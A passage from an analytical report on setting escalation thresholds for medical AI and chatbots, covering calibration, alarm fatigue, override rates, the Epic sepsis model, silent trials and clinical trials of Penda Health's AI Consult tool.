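| 10 | 1% | no | 0 | 6 | 6 |

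If the probabilities were accurate and a missed escalation counted five times as much as an unnecessary one, the best threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%. In this example, that threshold escalates only the first two cases and gives a weighted error of 10. The best threshold here is between 4% and 6%, which gives a weighted error of 2, so the service might choose 5%.

The fitted cut-off works even though this model greatly understates the risk, because only the order of the cases matters. If the model halved every probability, the fitted cut-off would be 2.5% and the same six people would go to hospital. The service could instead put the fitted threshold in the prompt. A 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the service would be giving this model a ratio of 19 to get the behaviour that clinicians wanted from a ratio of five. A cut-off applied outside the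 model is more dependable, since the model can't respond to it too weakly or too strongly. But the product has to keep the written advice consistent with the cut-off, or the user may see an emergency banner above a paragraph recommending rest.

Another option is to correct the model's probabilities before setting the threshold. *Temperature scaling* and *Platt scaling* are simple formulas, fitted on labelled cases, that stretch or shift the probabilities without retraining the model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied them to several small models on triage data. For one model, the calibration error, which measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.108 to 0.013. If its cost ratio changes, a service with corrected probabilities can calculate the new threshold directly, whereas a service with a fitted cut-off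 has to search for a new one.

Neither approach can correct a poor ranking. Zhou also tried an outside cut-off on the earthquake system, set to flag 38 buildings, the same number as with steering. Based on the reported d' and c, the cut-off caught 25 unsafe buildings and raised 13 false alarms, while steering caught 28 and raised 10. Zhou attributes the difference to poorly calibrated probabilities, but poor calibration alone wouldn't matter if the buildings were ranked correctly. A difference of three buildings is also too small to show that steering is generally better.

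A fitted cut-off can become wrong when the model changes. If an update halved every stated probability in the example and the service kept its 5% cut-off, it would miss case 6 and raise one false alarm, increasing the total loss from 2 to 6. The new model might still rank patients as well as the old one, in which case a test of discrimination would not detect the problem.

A different mix of patients can move the cut-off even more. Four of the ten reviewed cases are emergencies. Suppose the service advises 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 have an emergency, and the cases within each group resemble those in the table. The 5% cut-off then produces 3,300 false alarms and no misses. A 20% cut-off produces no false alarms and misses 50 emergencies, which is equivalent to 250 false alarms if each miss counts as five. Ten cases are far too few to establish that a cut-off raises no false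 alarms, but the fitted cut-off should still be higher where emergencies are rarer. The reviewed sample should therefore have the same share of emergencies as the service's users, or the service should weight the cases to match.

A threshold chosen from a small sample is also unstable. If the reviewers had judged case 6 not to be an emergency, the best threshold would have been around 10% instead of 5%. Testing a threshold on the cases used to choose it makes it look better than it is. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) avoids this by splitting the cases into two parts. The first supplies a list of candidate thresholds, and the second gives an upper limit on the error rate at each. The method uses the lowest threshold whose limit is acceptable, and escalates every case of that type if none qualifies.

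The same approach would require a fairly large sample in triage. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the people told to stay at home have an emergency, a service would need to review 299 of them and find no emergencies. If it were choosing among ten candidate cut-offs, the number would rise to 528, because the method applies a stricter limit to each one.

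## Hospital alarms and alerts in daily use

A threshold that works on reviewed cases can cause trouble once staff have to respond to every warning it produces. Hospitals have decades of records on this problem, because bedside monitors, prescribing software and sepsis predictors all warn staff and leave them to act. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that makers of patient monitors deliberately accept many false alarms, presumably because missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending a nurse to check on a healthy patient.

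### Bedside monitors

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound and the rest appeared only as text. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

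Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the full recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient produced 45% of all the alarms, but even if every one of those was false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

| Alarm | Number checked | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 86.8% |
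| Pause in heartbeat | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 96.7% |

Some of the excess alarms came from thresholds that didn't suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the default limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Other alarms were accurate but unnecessary. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment under the guidelines, and the manufacturer's default was a silent message. The hospital had made the alarm audible, but silenced it again after the study.

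Poor discrimination caused many of the asystole alarms. In 91% of the false alarms the researchers checked, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven available ECG signals. Software that used all seven could have avoided most of these alarms without raising its threshold for reporting a stopped heart.

Ventricular tachycardia alarms show how far a threshold can safely be raised. There were 168 true alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Waiting 30 seconds to sound the alarm would therefore delay help in these life-threatening cases. Waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept all 12.

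The researchers checked only alarms that occurred, so their study can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed. Most alarm records have this gap, which means they can give a positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were right) but not a hit rate.

### Alarm fatigue and its possible causes

Drew and colleagues define alarm fatigue as clinicians becoming desensitised by numerous alarms, many of them false or clinically irrelevant. They describe a patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death, which the press reported in 2010.

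The definition of alarm fatigue includes both the fatigue and its supposed cause, the number of alarms, and there is no agreed way to measure either the fatigue or its link to that number. Staff may be fatigued because they get too many alerts, because too few of the alerts are true, or because the same alert keeps coming back. Lowering a threshold usually increases the number of alerts and reduces the share that are true, so a hospital that changes its threshold can't easily tell which change affected its staff.

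In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the causes of alert fatigue using records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

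Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, while their number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. The lower rate could reflect a limit on how much extra work fits into a visit, rather than inattention. The typical clinician received about three reminders per visit. Accepting 20% of three reminders means acting on 0.6 per visit, and accepting 14% of four means acting on 0.56, so the number acted on barely changes.

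Repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug warnings. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues use repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't review a million alerts by hand. That seems reasonable, since clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode 88% of its repeats, and a doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test has little reason to decide differently a month later.

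Only one of the six new reminders in the study showed the pattern expected if repetition itself wore people down, with acceptance starting high and then falling. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients had probably already had the vaccine. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting research participants fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But acceptance doesn't always decline. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers that certain patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of them in every year from 2020 to 2024.

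Uninformative alerts therefore explain the evidence better than exposure alone, although all of that evidence except the recruitment trial comes from comparing clinicians or years. A survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), also found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. However, low fatigue scores in a survey could also mean that staff ignore the alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff reported little fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

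### What an override rate measures

Prescribing software records whether a doctor overrides a warning, so the override rate is easy to calculate. Ancker and colleagues report that a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues put the rate between 49% and 96% and found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings.

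An override can be the right decision, so in most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians checked patients' records and judged whether each override was appropriate. The table uses figures from one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, which covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

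| Warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Warnings wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Dose too high for the patient's kidneys, or similar | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings equally often, but most of the kidney warnings deserved a response. Most of the allergy warnings were unnecessary, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, so the software should give fewer of them. Anyone who saw only the override rates might raise both thresholds, which would also remove kidney warnings that doctors should act on.

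Whether an override is judged appropriate also depends on who writes the criteria. Across the studies of drug-interaction warnings, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 84%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, so part of that range probably reflects differences in the reviewers' thresholds rather than in the doctors' behaviour.

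An override rate can also fall without any change in how people respond to the remaining alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists overrode 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. If they treated the remaining 50 as before, they would override 43 of them, or 86%. They would still save the time they had spent on the alerts that were removed.

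Hospitals can also lower the override rate by making alerts harder to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Some of the difference is due to how serious the flagged problems were, and some to how hard the alerts were to dismiss.

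Comparisons between departments can also mislead, because busy wards differ in their patients, staffing and kind of work as well as in their alert counts. Clinicians accepted 96% of the genetic painkiller alerts in emergency departments and 48% in family and internal medicine. But they accepted only 40% when the patient had already taken this type of painkiller, compared with 96% when the patient hadn't. The departments may differ because family doctors see more patients who already take these painkillers. Some alerts also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that went off when a patient's long-term problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient was in hospital for something else.

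### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. At a cut-off of 6, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. These results imply a d' of about 0.5 and a c of about +0.7. The hospital had both many false alarms and many misses because the model discriminated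 poorly. Lowering the cut-off until it caught 60% of cases would have raised false alarms in about 40% of stays without sepsis.

Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The two had defined the start of sepsis differently. Epic used the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so a score that reflected the clinician's existing suspicion could count as a correct detection. The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after that moment.

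Results from later tests of the original model varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines three studies with 922,754 cases and gives an average area of 0.65, but attributes 99.7% of the variation in results to real differences rather than chance. The studies used three different cut-offs. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in two county emergency departments, an alert occurred in 41% of the visits that involved sepsis. Counting only alerts within a six-hour window reduced that rate to 14.7%.

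### The second version at different hospitals

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at all four. The study compared the sites using the cut-off at each that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The d' values in the table are calculated from the hit rates and false-alarm rates.

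| Health system | Cut-off score | False-alarm rate | d' | Positive predictive value | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 1.2 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 1.4 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 1.8 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 2.0 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

A hospital that copied another's cut-off could make a serious mistake. A cut-off of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, because each site had adjusted the model separately and treated different patients. Positive predictive value depends partly on how common sepsis is, so it doesn't rank the sites by discrimination. MetroHealth had the highest d', but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because only 1.8% of its visits involved sepsis, compared with Oregon's 6.4%.

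The 60% hit rate also overstates the model's performance. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the hit rate there falls to about 42%.

Lead time is the interval between the first alert and the start of sepsis, and it covers only the patients the model caught. A long lead time is of little use if the staff already suspect sepsis. Oregon's median was 10.3 hours when measured to the start of sepsis, but 3.4 hours when measured to the first sign that a clinician had recognised it. The definition of sepsis required an order for cultures and antibiotics, so it left out patients whom nobody treated. An alert that prompted those orders could also help a patient meet the definition, and the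 alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model's launch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

Even within one hospital group, a single cut-off can perform so differently in younger and older patients that an average over all ages describes neither group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted new version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, using Epic's suggested starting cut-off of 25. Among patients under 34, it caught 35% of sepsis cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Among those over 69, it caught 67% with a false-alarm rate of 32%.

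### Counting patients and counting alerts

The number of flagged cases staff review to find one true case is the inverse of the positive predictive value, so a value of 12.5% means eight reviews per true case. The number depends on how cases are counted and how soon sepsis must follow. Wong and colleagues found that staff would evaluate 4 to 8 patients per sepsis case if each patient counted once and sepsis could occur at any time during the stay. If every score above the cut-off counted separately and sepsis had to follow within four hours, the number rose to between 24 and 69. Both ranges are correct, but the lower one suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list, while the higher one suits a hospital that expects a nurse to respond to each alert.

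Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap, with 6 false alerts per true one when they counted patients and 24 when they counted individual scores. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The lower value is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found for individual scores over four hours. One possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour after admission, so the fact that sepsis is most common early in a stay could not raise the area under the curve. They also used the version of the model without local adjustment.

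The two studies suggest that silencing repeated alerts reduces the burden but can make the alerts worse at predicting sepsis. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, close to chance. An early false alarm often silenced the alert that should have come just before sepsis began. A count of alerts per patient-day would show the reduction in alerts but not these missed warnings.

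### Running a system silently before launch

The Boston hospitals ran the model without showing its scores to staff, which is called a silent trial or shadow mode. This lets a hospital choose its cut-off using current patients, without alerts influencing the treatment that is later used to define a true case. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), a British hospital trust used a silent period to choose the settings for a system that flags suspicious X-rays.

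A silent trial can estimate hits, misses and the number of alerts to expect. Because nobody responds to the alerts, it can't measure overrides or fatigue, or, as *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out, any reduction in staff workload. Silent trials are also harder to run once staff depend on a system. The four sites in Wong and colleagues' study were already using the original model for patient care, so they couldn't switch it off to test both versions silently. The way silent trials are run varies a good deal, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that there is still no formal guidance on how to run one.

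### Which measures work for a chatbot

A chatbot often has no alert log, because it escalates in a sentence within a reply. A developer first has to create a log by labelling whether the chatbot escalated in each of a random sample of conversations. The labels will depend on the judge's own threshold for what counts as escalation, as they do in tests of free-text advice. The table lists the nearest chatbot equivalent of each hospital measure.

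| Hospital measure | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per patient-day | Escalations per 1,000 conversations, and per regular user per month | Well |
| Positive predictive value | Share of escalated conversations that clinicians judge to have needed it | Fairly well, but the patient's outcome is usually unknown |
| Cases reviewed per true case | Conversations a human reviewer reads per real emergency | Well, if the product has human reviewers |
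| Lead time | Messages between the first clear sign of danger and the escalation | Well |
| Override rate | Share of users who don't follow the advice | Poorly, because the developer rarely knows |
| Share of overrides judged appropriate | Share of those users who were right not to follow it | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Silent trial | A new version answers copies of real messages, and users don't see its replies | Well for the next reply only |

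A click on a crisis-line number is some evidence that a user followed the advice, but a user who doesn't click hasn't necessarily overridden it, since they may have phoned a friend or gone to hospital. A silent trial can assess only the next reply, because a different reply would have changed what the user wrote afterwards.

The labelled sample also has to include conversations without an escalation, or it will have the same main weakness as the monitor records. Missed emergencies are rare in these conversations. For assistant B at 1% prevalence, clinicians who read 1,000 of them would expect to find about three missed emergencies.

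Alarm fatigue probably carries over to chatbots unevenly, because most users see far fewer warnings than an intensive care nurse hears in a shift. The people closest to the nurse's position are reviewers working through a queue of flagged conversations and regular users who find "see a doctor" at the end of every answer. For those regular users, repetition may matter more than the total number of warnings, so a developer should count how often the chatbot repeats advice it has already given the same person about the same complaint.

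## Trials in which people act on the advice

A chatbot's developer rarely learns whether a user went to hospital when told to, but researchers running a trial can record what people do after getting the advice. Some people ignore a warning, and others seek help although the system told them to wait. The hit rate that matters to patients is the share of emergencies in which someone acts, which depends on the person as well as the system.

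### The operating point of a person and a system together

Let *a* be the share of people who go to hospital when the system tells them to, and *b* the share who go when it tells them to wait. If people respond in the same way whether or not they have an emergency, their combined hit rate and false-alarm rate are

$$H' = aH + b(1-H), \qquad F' = aF + b(1-F)$$

The gap between the two rates, *H'* − *F'*, equals (*a* − *b*)(*H* − *F*). Unless everyone follows every piece of advice, the gap shrinks and the advice loses some of its value.

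Suppose again that people follow half of assistant A's warnings and 90% of B's, and that 5% of those told to wait go to hospital anyway. In the last row of the table, A's users also have some idea of how ill they are. They follow 95% of the warnings in real emergencies and 40% of the false alarms. When A tells them to wait, 40% of those with an emergency go anyway, as do 5% of the others.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
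|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| A, half of warnings followed | 48% | 18.5% | 0.84 | +0.48 |
| B alone | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | +0.56 |
| B, 90% of warnings followed | 64.5% | 9% | 1.70 | +0.48 |
| A, with users who can judge its advice | 92% | 15.5% | 2.44 | −0.20 |

A escalates much more readily than B, but people discount its warnings, so people advised by A end up with the same criterion as people advised by B. The two combinations differ only in discrimination, which is better with B. In the last row, people and system together do better than A alone. Letting people decide for themselves therefore helps only if they can tell good advice from bad.

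### Aids prone to false alarms or to misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared two aids with opposite thresholds. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. A quarter of the students had no aid. The others heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

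The students' rates in the table are calculated from how often they agreed with the aid.

| Aid | Aid's hit rate | Aid's false-alarm rate | Students' hit rate | Students' false-alarm rate | Students' d' | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 96% | 7% | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 20% | 0% | 96% | 18% | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 100% | 80% | 93% | 30% | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

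The imperfect aids had thresholds at opposite extremes, but the students using them had similar criteria, about −0.4 and −0.5. As in the invented example, the aids' thresholds mainly affected the students' discrimination. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did significantly worse than students with no aid.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while the system is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. The prediction held for misses. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid, but watched the gauge more closely when the aid was silent.

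False alarms reduced both. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse at the joystick task before any alert sounded, which suggests they were watching the gauge then too, even though this aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may damage trust in the aid as a whole.

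Rice and McCarley reported the same asymmetry in 2011. A further experiment, with aids that were right between 55% and 100% of the time, found effects in both directions, with false alarms slightly reducing reliance and misses slightly reducing compliance.

These results favour a higher threshold than the cost ratio alone would suggest, but they may not apply to a chatbot's users. The students could check the gauge, so they caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone aid missed. A person with chest pain has no such gauge, and if they trust advice to wait, the system's miss may go unnoticed. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe such over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes. False alarms were also a much smaller share of alerts in the experiment than they would be in ordinary use. Even the false-alarm-prone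 aid was right in 56% of its alerts, compared with 3% for assistant A at 1% prevalence.

### Members of the public using chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

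The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Right level of care | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 64.7% | 94.7% |
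| Llama 3 alone | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| Command R+ alone | 55.5% | 90.8% |
| People using any of the models | 44.2% or less | 34.5% or less |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group and all three model groups tended to choose care that was too mild. GPT-4o's users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance.

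Some of the loss came from what people left out. The first message lacked important information in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

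More of the loss came after the model had given useful information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but at most about a third of people's final answers included one. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 39% were right, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. In this they were closer to the invented users who discount all warnings equally than to those who can judge them.

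This analysis tracks the conditions mentioned in each conversation, not the recommended level of care, so it can't show how many people received the right advice about urgency and rejected it. Even if everyone had followed the advice the models gave in the direct test, more than 40% would have chosen the wrong level of care.

The participants were also not ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues found that a model's score on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well its users did. Simulated users were no substitute for real ones either. A language model playing the patient chose the right level of care in 57% of conversations, and for most combinations of model and scenario it was always right or always wrong.

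### Green, yellow and red warnings in Nairobi

Clinicians have more training than the public and can examine the patient, so they should be better at judging advice. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of study and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at several points in a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can view or ignore. A red warning appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the decision is still theirs.

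*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave a random half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the rest, it ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits.

After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the reviewers saw only the notes and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study, and several researchers worked for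 OpenAI or Penda.

Penda set the threshold for each colour by putting definitions and examples in the prompt. It made missing vital signs a red warning because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red warnings for incomplete medical histories. The requests for fuller histories were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too much change in how clinicians worked, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. It added the yellow level for problems that didn't justify an interruption.

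To measure how clinicians responded to the warnings, Penda counted visits "left in red", in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. Coaching probably explains much of this change, but Penda had also revised the prompts and fixed slow responses during the first month.

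A rate of zero would not be ideal, because some red warnings are wrong. The next table shows how often the reviewing physicians found an error, by the tool's final colour. It includes the warnings recorded silently.

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

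The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests. The reviewers found more than half of the diagnoses left in red acceptable. A clinician under pressure to clear every red warning might change a sound diagnosis, or reword the notes until the colour changed.

### A later trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether AI Consult helped patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, or harm from a missed diagnosis.

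Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to 1 more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a small improvement.

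A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases, so the clinicians don't seem to have been filtering out bad warnings. If a warning prevented harm only when the clinician followed it fully, a tool that flagged every serious error would prevent about a fifth of the harm from those errors.

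The effect may have been weaker because the trial, unlike the earlier study, introduced no extra incentives to follow the warnings. Prior experience could also have narrowed the difference between the groups. During the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, clinicians with the tool gradually began to avoid mistakes before it flagged them. If some of those clinicians were in the trial's control group, they may have kept what they had learned.

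### Hospital alerts and patient outcomes

An alert can also be correct and noticed without helping the patient. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested alerts for a sudden loss of kidney function in 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. The software selected only patients who met a standard definition of the condition, so false alarms were not the main problem. It then randomly decided whether to alert each patient's clinicians.

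Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without one had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, according to an NHS summary. Clinicians who received alerts ordered slightly more tests and recorded the condition more often. Physician's Weekly reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. The difference in this subgroup may be due to chance, but it shows why a trial should count deaths as well as clinicians' responses.

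Randomised trials of kidney alerts have had less encouraging results than non-randomised studies. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten non-randomised studies and three randomised trials. Seven of the ten studies reported better outcomes, while the three trials suggested less benefit and possible harm in some groups. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* and found no link between alerts and lower mortality, although kidney injury progressed less often with alerts.

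The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts had a more favourable result. Arabi and colleagues (2025) switched on alerts in a random order across the wards of five Saudi hospitals. In wards still waiting, the system generated alerts but didn't show them to staff. Critical Care Reviews reports that nurses and physicians acknowledged more than 70% of visible alerts, which came with instructions for assessing the patient. About 3% of patients died whether or not alerts were visible, but after adjustment for changes over time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts.

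The size of the benefit depends heavily on that adjustment, because the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic and more patients had COVID-19 in the later periods. Patients on wards with visible alerts also had more *C. difficile* infections, a known side effect of antibiotics, and more of them started dialysis. Both may be harms of treating more people, and a count of needless alerts would not include them.

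### Rare harms, new models and untested thresholds

Trials are usually too small to detect rare harms. In the AI Consult trial, reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients. That result is compatible with a serious harm rate of about 1 in 1,600, which would mean around 250 patients harmed across the 400,000 visits Penda receives each year. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

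Rare benefits are equally hard to measure. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. In the earlier Penda study, another infant died after the tool produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and a breathing assessment. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were unreliable at the time. These cases illustrate how a warning can help or fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

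A result may also stop applying when the model changes. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and a newer model given the same prompt could mark different cases red. Penda could run old notes through the new model to measure the change in warnings. But it couldn't assume that clinicians would follow the new warnings at the old rate, which may depend on how many warnings they get and how often those are right.

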